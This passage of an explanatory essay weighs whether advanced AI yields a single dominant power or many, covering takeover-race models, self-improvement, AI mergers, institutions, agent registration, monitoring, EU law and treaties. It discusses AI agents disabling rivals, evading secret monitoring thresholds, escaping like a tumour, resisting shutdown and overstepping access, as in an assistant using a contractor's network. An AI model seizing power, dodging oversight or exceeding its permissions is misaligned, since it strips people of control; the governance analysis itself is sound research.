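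The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, the chance that one power ever took over would be only about 18 per cent. The risk might fall like this if rival agents spread through space, where distance seems to favour defenders.

### The first race

The risk may be highest when the first AI strong enough to disable its rivals appears. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this moment in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*. The leading AI prepares an attack as soon as it can, and its rival starts preparing a defence when it reaches the same stage. The leader wins if

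attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the rival is behind. The time each AI takes to develop drops out, because it delays both equally.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A rival 15 days behind is safe on day 18, before the attack. A rival 60 days behind would not be safe until day 63, so it loses. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add a few days' uncertainty to each number in the first case, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3 per cent. With the same uncertainty, a lag of 27 days would raise the leader's chance to 50 per cent, and a lag of 36 days would raise it to 98 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody can yet estimate well.

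Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, at least at first. If a system has 100 security flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1 per cent chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker found. If the defender has the resources to find and fix 95 of them, its chance rises to 95 per cent.

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 2. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If a failed attack still left it with 6, any chance of success would be enough. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because a rival might strike while it is preparing its own attack.

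More rivals make victory harder. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals would beat all ten only 35 per cent of the time. But if the rivals ran on the same software, the attacker might be able to defeat them all by exploiting one flaw.

The model covers only the first encounter, leaves out bargaining and assumes that a completed defence works forever. It is therefore much more useful for judging whether several powers could emerge than whether they would last.

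### Does a small lead grow?

Many predictions of a single winner rely on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself. Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that the leader pulls far ahead only if its abilities double in much less time than its rivals need to catch up.

Suppose each AI's ability doubles every three months once it starts improving itself. A leader with a six-month head start stays four times as capable as its rival. If abilities doubled every week, the same head start would make it about 67 million times as capable.

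If self-improvement has diminishing returns, the leader's relative advantage shrinks over time. Suppose an AI's ability grows with the square of the time since it began improving itself. A leader with a six-month head start is four times as capable as its rival a year after the leader began (12²/6² = 4), but only 11 per cent more capable after ten years.

Millidge leans weakly towards diminishing returns. Developers have had to multiply their resources for each further improvement of the same size, and in January 2026 training a new model commonly took three to six months. This evidence is circumstantial, as Millidge says, and an AI that could learn new skills without retraining might improve much faster.

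The leader also has to turn its intelligence into power before the others catch up. It might sabotage their training with a cyberattack in that time, but winning elections or buying most of the world's computers would probably take longer than a few months. Safeguards against such takeovers make a world of many agents more likely, because they would also stop a well-meaning AI from disabling a dangerous one.

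### Stronger than anyone, weaker than everyone

An agent could also take over slowly, by growing a little faster than its rivals. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a larger empire has more cities, which pay for more soldiers, who conquer more land. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps extending the lead, but human opponents often ally against the leader.

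Suppose one agent has 30 per cent of all power and seven others have 10 per cent each. The leader can beat any one of them but not all seven together. If its power grows by 10 per cent a year and theirs by 8 per cent, it will take about 46 years to match their combined strength. The others can stop it by uniting before then. If every agent's growth slows as it gets bigger, the leader may never reach that point, and Millidge thinks such a balance could last indefinitely.

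*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* acknowledges that alliances form more easily in games than they did in history. Players can talk instantly, and most care only about winning. The games also tend to end with two blocs of nearly equal strength. This plurality is fragile because one decisive defeat would leave a single bloc in control.

Even if many agents survived on Earth, one of them could still end up with nearly everything within reach in space. An agent that controlled most of the Sun's energy might stop its rivals from launching probes without destroying them. Millidge estimates that it would have to keep this up for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its own colonies were too well established for anyone to displace.

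### What stops an empire from growing?

Ancient empires could grow by conquest, but none took over the world. In *Ultimate limits alignment* (2022), Millidge attributes this to the difficulty of controlling the people who run an empire. A pharaoh has to rely on generals, who may try to seize the throne, and tax collectors, who may keep the taxes. Millidge argues that how large an organisation can grow depends on how well it can keep its parts loyal, and that large empires almost always collapse through internal politics.

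An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, applied the same idea to companies in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. If all the workers were AIs that shared the chief executive's aims, most of those costs would disappear. Dai thinks some countries might put their whole economies under one AI to outcompete the rest. But if several countries did this with equally good AIs, they would become a few giant rivals.

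Suppose each worker in a company adds 1 unit of output, and coordinating each pair of workers uses up 0.001 units. A company of *n* workers then has a net output of about *n* − 0.0005*n*², which is highest at 1,000 workers. If the workers were copies of one mind and coordinating each pair used up a hundredth as much, the best size would be 100,000. Easier coordination allows much larger organisations, but there is still a best size unless coordination uses up no output at all.

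Companies also leave decisions to local managers because those managers know things that headquarters doesn't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this reason by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent anywhere. In their model, once headquarters can own that knowledge, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > 1 + 3α

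Here λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs all the branches together, and α is the share of that effort's value a manager could get without headquarters. If managers could get 40 per cent alone, λ would have to be above 2.2, but if they could get only 10 per cent, 1.3 would be enough. The model predicts larger companies and more concentrated industries, but a single world power would require far more concentration than that.

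### Copies that act as one

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers human minds running on computers. Some groups of copies might become "superorganisms", whose members willingly accept deletion for the good of the group. Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, copy it for each short task and then delete the copy. Restarting from the saved version would also stop the copies' loyalties from drifting. When wages barely cover the cost of computing, even a modest advantage could let such groups outbid everyone else.

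Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies using the enemy's hardware.

Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to bring that learning together in one mind. A group that keeps returning to one saved version therefore gives up much of its ability to innovate. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts would bring most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks, so groups of copies might be somewhat larger than today's organisations without taking over the world.

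Identical copies of an AI can also fight if their instructions conflict, as in Anthropic's tests. Shulman's groups need copies that agree on their goals, and starting from the same file does not guarantee that.

### Merging by agreement

AIs could consolidate without a war. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares them with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. If they merge, they avoid some of that work but have more trouble keeping managers loyal. Two AIs could build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and hand everything over to it. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a singleton this way.

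AIs that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. This process could stop when two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

Merging could be bad for people even if it ended all wars between AIs. Hanson has suggested that AIs might respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that merged AIs would not need such laws. Dai also points out that an AI that lets people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, and so would be at a disadvantage.

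Current AI models can't merge in this way, and nobody can write down their goals precisely enough to average them. Shulman describes a more gradual route, in which two superorganisms that distrust each other send joint teams of inspectors into both territories. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, and their minds are regularly reset to a saved version, so they can't carry secrets back to their own side. Each side can therefore allow much closer inspection than it otherwise would. If enough groups joined, the inspectors could enforce one set of rules everywhere, and the world would have a singleton.

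### Bodies, cancer and the speed of light

Millidge compares such mergers to the origin of multicellular life. Single cells once had to do everything for themselves. Some lineages formed bodies in which cells could specialise, and those bodies grew far larger than any single cell. AIs that can share their thoughts directly might likewise form minds made up of many smaller ones.

Bodies get cancer when a cell starts multiplying at the expense of the rest. A merged mind could have the same problem if one of its parts began copying itself in this way. If it had a million parts, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing this in a given year, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did so that year. Larger minds would need better defences, though elephants show that this is possible, since they get no more cancer than much smaller animals. An AI that multiplied like this might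 be more dangerous than a tumour, because most tumours die with the body, while an AI could escape and start its own population.

A merger might also be temporary. Some slime moulds live as separate cells, come together to reproduce and then scatter again. If AIs could merge and separate as easily, the world might alternate between one power and many.

The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large mind can work together. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth, 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit and more than four years to reach the nearest star system. A colony around another star would therefore have to make its own decisions. If its aims drifted noticeably within 10,000 years, its founder could detect the drift and send a correction in time only if the colony was within about 5,000 light years, a range that covers a small part of the galaxy.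 An AI that expected such drift might choose not to send the colony.

But distance doesn't rule out a singleton, which need not be a single mind. Colonies could form one without exchanging messages if they all had the same rules and each reliably enforced them on itself.

### What would a merged power value?

A power that won by conquest could value anything, including paper clips, but one that formed by agreement would have to offer each member a reason to join. Millidge compares this to liberalism, which let people with different beliefs cooperate and helped liberal societies outcompete many others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A merged mind might grow similarly by leaving its members free to pursue different aims.

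What each agent gets would depend on the terms of the agreement. Suppose agent A wants paper clips, agent B wants staples, and they build an AI that maximises 0.6 × clips + 0.4 × staples. If a tonne of steel makes as many clips as staples, the AI will make only clips, because each clip counts for more than a staple, and B will get nothing. If the AI maximised 0.6 × log(clips) + 0.4 × log(staples) instead, it would use 60 per cent of the steel for clips and 40 per cent for staples.

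An agreement also protects only its parties. If the weights reflected each member's power, people with 1 per cent of the power might get a weight of 1 per cent, and people nobody needed might get none. Shulman notes that copied minds could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent dictatorship equally well.

If consolidation is likely in the end, how it happens may matter more than when. Suppose that each year there is a 0.02 per cent chance of conquest and a 0.08 per cent chance of a merger by agreement. The merger would then come first about four times out of five. Halving both chances would double the expected wait but leave those odds unchanged.

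## Which institutions could keep such a world stable, and at what cost?

Institutions with little central power can keep the peace among agents that gain from dealing with one another. They have much less influence over an agent that needs no partners, such as one that seeks only growth and can supply itself. Stopping such an agent may require an authority powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

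### Merchants who shared news of cheats

Reputation lets a group punish cheats without a court. The economist Avner Greif's best-known example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They shipped goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily keep the money or lie about the price. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif argued from surviving letters that the merchants told each other about cheats and all refused to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them.

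Suppose an agent earns 2 a year by honest work, could steal 10 instead in any one year, and values each year 0.9 times as much as the one before. Working honestly forever is worth 20 in total. If only the victim refuses to rehire a thief, and the thief finds a new employer after one year without work, stealing is worth 10 + 0.81 × 20 = 26.2. If nobody ever hires the thief again, stealing is worth only 10. Shared punishment also lowers the wage needed to keep an agent honest, from about 5.3 a year if only the victim punishes theft to 1 if all employers do.

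Each merchant also had a selfish reason to join in the punishment by refusing to hire known cheats. A cheat had no reputation left to lose, so he would steal again unless his new employer paid him more than an honest agent. Refusing to hire him therefore saved the merchant money, whereas agents in Chassang's farming game could drop the last rule of enforcement without losing anything.

Historians dispute the example. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the Maghribi traders also relied on courts, and that their letters contain little evidence of collective punishment. Greif rejects this reading. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, reputation supplemented the law rather than replacing it.

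AI agents could share news of cheating far faster than the medieval Maghribi merchants did. But an AI agent caught cheating might come back under a new name or send a copy with a clean record, which a merchant in the Maghribis' small community could not simply do.

### Commons without an owner

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people avoid overusing shared resources. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users ran themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check compliance, and the rule stopped anyone from buying extra cattle just to use the free grass.

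Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements tended to share eight features. The right-hand column lists what each could mean for AI agents that share a pool of computing power.

| Ostrom's principle | A version for AI agents |
|---|---|
| **Clear limits on the resource and its users** | A list of the agents that may use the pool |
| **Rules that fit local conditions** | Quotas that follow the pool's real capacity |
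| **Users help to change the rules** | Owners vote on the quotas |
| **Monitors answer to the users** | Every owner can read the usage log |
| **Penalties start small and rise** | A warning, then slower service, then expulsion |
| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | An arbitrator whom the owners choose in advance |
| **Outside authorities let users organise** | The state leaves the quotas alone |
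| **Large systems have several layers** | Each pool handles its own disputes and passes up only wider ones |

Small first penalties matter because agents make mistakes, and harsh retaliation can turn one error into a long feud. A 2010 review of 91 studies by Michael Cox and colleagues found Ostrom's principles well supported. But most of those studies followed communities whose members expected to stay for life, and newcomers can overwhelm this kind of arrangement. Ostrom describes how growing numbers of boats, and conflicts among their owners, defeated attempts to organise the fishery at Bodrum in Turkey, and new AI agents could arrive far faster than those boats did.

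Layers of small groups may help large populations of agents cooperate, since Willis and colleagues found that groups of 4 kept up cooperation much better than groups of 64. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving communities of agents their own currencies, perhaps following Ostrom's principles, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread. But Ostrom's seventh principle shows that even local control depends on a more powerful authority leaving it alone.

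### Contracts and mediators

Contracts and mediators can make cooperation the better choice even when players meet only once, if somebody enforces them. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner gets 0. Both players then sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. A lone defector now ends up with 1 and its partner with 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each still gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

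A mediator can support cooperation without payments. Players may let it move for them, and everyone knows in advance what it will do. It cooperates for both players if both delegate, and if only one delegates, it defects for that player. Two players that delegate get 2 each, while a player that refuses and defects gets 1, because the mediator defects too.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these two mechanisms with repetition and reputation. They used four games:

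- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs above.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gains $2 from the other, so each wants to undercut the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, each of three players decides whether to contribute a unit, which grows by half before all three share it equally.

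The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, tried every combination of models three times, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. With repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, they changed partners every round but could see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's past partners. For contracts and mediators, every model proposed one, all of them voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

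The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 per cent means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from a population divided equally among the six models.

| Mechanism | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
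| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | Not measured |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 23% | Not measured |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

With no mechanism, every model but GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half its choices in most games, but selection removed it, which destroyed the remaining cooperation. With a mechanism in place, selection removed the models that used it badly, and cooperation became almost complete. Under mediation, for instance, GPT-4o often failed to delegate and achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain, against 87 per cent for Gemini with reasoning.

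Reputation did worst of the mechanisms, although in theory the version with fuller records can support cooperation as well as the others can. The models punished partners that had just defected, but they also trusted partners that had just cooperated less than partners with no record. Greif's merchants rewarded honest agents with more work, but these models did not reward cooperation. Longer records also reduced cooperation. The weakness may lie in the models, in which case better training could help.

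These results favour contracts and mediators more than real conditions would. The experiment carried out every payment and every mediator's move automatically, so nobody could break a deal, and its largest games had three players. Selection worked on a fixed list of six models, whereas a population that kept producing new ones might find ways to exploit the rules. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues add that the same tools could support collusion. Sellers could use an enforceable contract to keep prices high without giving their customers a vote on it.

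### Owners, copies and whole populations

A contract is hard to enforce against an agent that nobody can identify. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because one of the agents has used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

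Part of the remedy is to tie each agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that states had to create legal identity for people too. The Qin state in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE, partly to collect taxes. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent, including those that other agents help create, carry an unforgeable identifier linked to its legal owner.

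They would also make agents deposit money before risky work and forfeit it if they act maliciously or negligently. If an agent could gain 100 by cheating and overseers caught one cheat in five, the deposit would have to exceed 500 to deter it. If they caught four in five, it would only have to exceed 125. Regulators could go further and ban all dealings with unregistered agents, an option that *Virtual Agent Economies* raises. The law would then enforce the refusal to trade that Chassang's norm enforcers rely on, even if few agents cared about the norm.

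Copying needs its own rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that owners decide in advance when their agents may copy themselves, and register each copy as soon as it is created. Some limits would apply to a whole group of agents as well as to each member. Otherwise, an owner whose agents were each limited to 100 trades an hour could make 100,000 by running 1,000 copies.

Registration does not stop someone from downloading a model and running copies on private hardware. It can only reduce what those copies get from registered agents. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that nobody can guarantee a unique identity for each copy without binding it to particular hardware, and that proof of what an agent is does not show how it will behave.

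Regulators would also have to monitor populations of agents, because agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each produced vulnerable software in under 3 per cent of cases when working alone, but in 43 per cent when researchers combined them. Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to look for sudden jumps in trading, groups that hoard computing power, and agents that create new agents unusually fast. Depending on the danger, the system could slow a few agents down, isolate them, or pause everything that isn't essential. AI overseers would handle routine cases and pass the hardest ones to people.

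Agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold, much as slightly faulty machines survive in Ely and Szentes's model. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the thresholds secret and change them. But this secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check whether the overseers applied the thresholds fairly.

When something goes wrong, finding the agent responsible can be very hard. Nugteren cites a test in which even leading AI systems identified the agent that caused a failure only 53.5 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest, in both papers, treating a coordinated group of agents as one legal entity, as the law treats a company.

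Arbel and colleagues propose companies that humans own and AIs run. Each company could hold property and be sued, and would need a secure digital certificate for every official act. The AIs in charge would have reason to keep the certificate from any AI that might waste the company's money, and badly run companies would go bankrupt. The companies that survive should then have steady goals and respond to fines. But the same selection could favour companies that reinvest everything they earn, and fines deter only what the law already forbids.

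Safety checks can also make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose a riskier rival, which is value erosion on a small scale. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certificates would let safer agents charge more, and that taxes would make agents pay for harm to others. They argue that many agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, since regulators can watch dealings between agents even when they can't read an agent's reasoning. But people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central registry and monitors and use them to do harm. Much of the scheme is still undeveloped, and the researchers recommend small trials first, such as managing one university's energy grid.

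### What the law says in late 2026

Most AI law covers what one company's system does and rarely addresses how several systems affect each other. The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its general rules cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026), but the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and policing, have been postponed from that date to December 2027.

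Some EU rules mention interaction between AI systems. Nugteren notes that the code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers should test for. Article 72(2) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how these interact with other systems. But each company sees only its own part of an interaction and has no channel for sharing what it finds. Draft guidelines from May 2026 treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, but this leaves out independent agents that do harm together without a common purpose.

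*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more optimistic, and finds that existing rules already address the main risks in principle. Liability is a clearer gap. According to *AI Identity*, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026. In May, Singapore's IMDA added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks to its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

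Older market rules are in some ways better suited to the problem. Since 2018, EU law has required stock exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, whichever programs are responsible. Competition law forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, and since January 2026 a California law, AB 325, has barred them from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of such an agreement. These competition laws are much harder to apply to separate programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement, as in Calvano's experiments.

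### Treaties that members can check

National rules apply only within a country's borders, so owners could move their agents to whichever country regulates them least. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe havens, and expect that these agreements may need verification. A treaty can end negative-sum competition if each side can see that the others are complying.

Arms control suggests that checking compliance matters a lot. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing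 Russia of developing a banned missile.

AI agents are harder to count than missiles, but they need computer chips, which could be monitored. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors can compare the records with what the developer declared. Governments would also track who owns the chips. Inspectors could then check whether developers obey a limit on training large models, but not how millions of agents behave afterwards.

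Inspectors also need to find violations quickly. Suppose a member hides a forbidden project in one of 200 data centres, and inspectors visit 20 of them at random each year. They have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in the first year and about a 65 per cent chance within ten years. That might deter a slow build-up of power, but not a project that could defeat everyone within a year.

Treaty members can also put pressure on those who stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. A growth-only agent that still had to buy chips might face similar pressure. One that made its own chips would have no reason to join, and the members could restrain it only by force. A treaty among the strong may also sacrifice everyone else's interests, as the Concert of Europe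 did.

### A central power that limits growth

Carlsmith's case for central restraint starts with agents that value only growth, which no deal can satisfy. If such agents have a lasting advantage, and a world full of them would plausibly be very bad, then somebody must prevent their creation or keep them too small to matter. This could include banning their construction and enforcing limits on reproduction, weapons, technical progress and settlement in space. Similar controls might be necessary anyway, to stop agents that want to cause suffering or to prevent the spread of an easy way to destroy the world.

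A ban on creating growth-only agents would not be enough, because competition could gradually turn other agents into them. The authority would have to keep watching for this, including among its own staff and machines, while still letting people learn and change their minds. Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows whether this much control is possible.

A policy of stopping rivals from growing could be frightening even if it succeeded, because a power that can do this can also stop any opposition. Carlsmith compares the policy to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him. People who argue for more control tend to imagine a version they would like, but they may get a totalitarian one.

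Even a well-meaning authority could cause stagnation. Carlsmith likens such an authority to the guilds and monopolies that kept out newcomers while their own work got worse. It might impose one culture everywhere and end the experiments that could show a better way to live. Mistakes could then become permanent, because no rival would be left to try something else.

A civilisation that restrained itself might also lose to aliens that had not. Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for this to happen, but is unsure.

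Despite these dangers, Carlsmith favours restraint, at least on growth-only agents. How much restraint is needed depends partly on how many kinds of values have an unfair advantage. The authority could leave everyone else free to compete if growth-only agents are the only serious threat, but it would have to interfere far more widely if scruples, caution or care for weak people are also lasting handicaps.

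### The case for staying decentralised

People who distrust a central power would rather make attacks harder. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as secure software and defences against pandemics. Many independent groups could then survive a hostile neighbour without having to trust a world authority with their future.

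Whether decentralisation is safer than a single authority depends mainly on how far one failure can spread. Suppose a single authority has a 10 per cent chance of going permanently wrong, and each of 100 independent powers has the same chance. If failures stay local, about ten powers go wrong and the other 90 carry on. If any one failure can ruin everyone, the chance that all 100 avoid it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. Decentralisation is much safer if defence is strong, but much more dangerous if one agent that pursues only growth can overrun the rest or one weapon can destroy everything. Millidge's analysis suggests that defence is strong between galaxies, but nobody has shown the same for rivals on one planet.

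A narrower authority might avoid some of the danger on both sides. For example, several independent bodies could share the task of detecting growth-only agents and act only when most of them agreed. That would make tyranny harder, but it would slow the response. If an agent doubled its numbers every day, a ten-day delay would let it become about a thousand times as numerous.

One reason to wait before creating a central authority is that a decentralised world can still create one later, whereas an authority that has removed all its rivals may be almost impossible to undo. But a ban on growth-only agents is possible only before agents have spread so far apart that nobody can enforce a rule on all of them.
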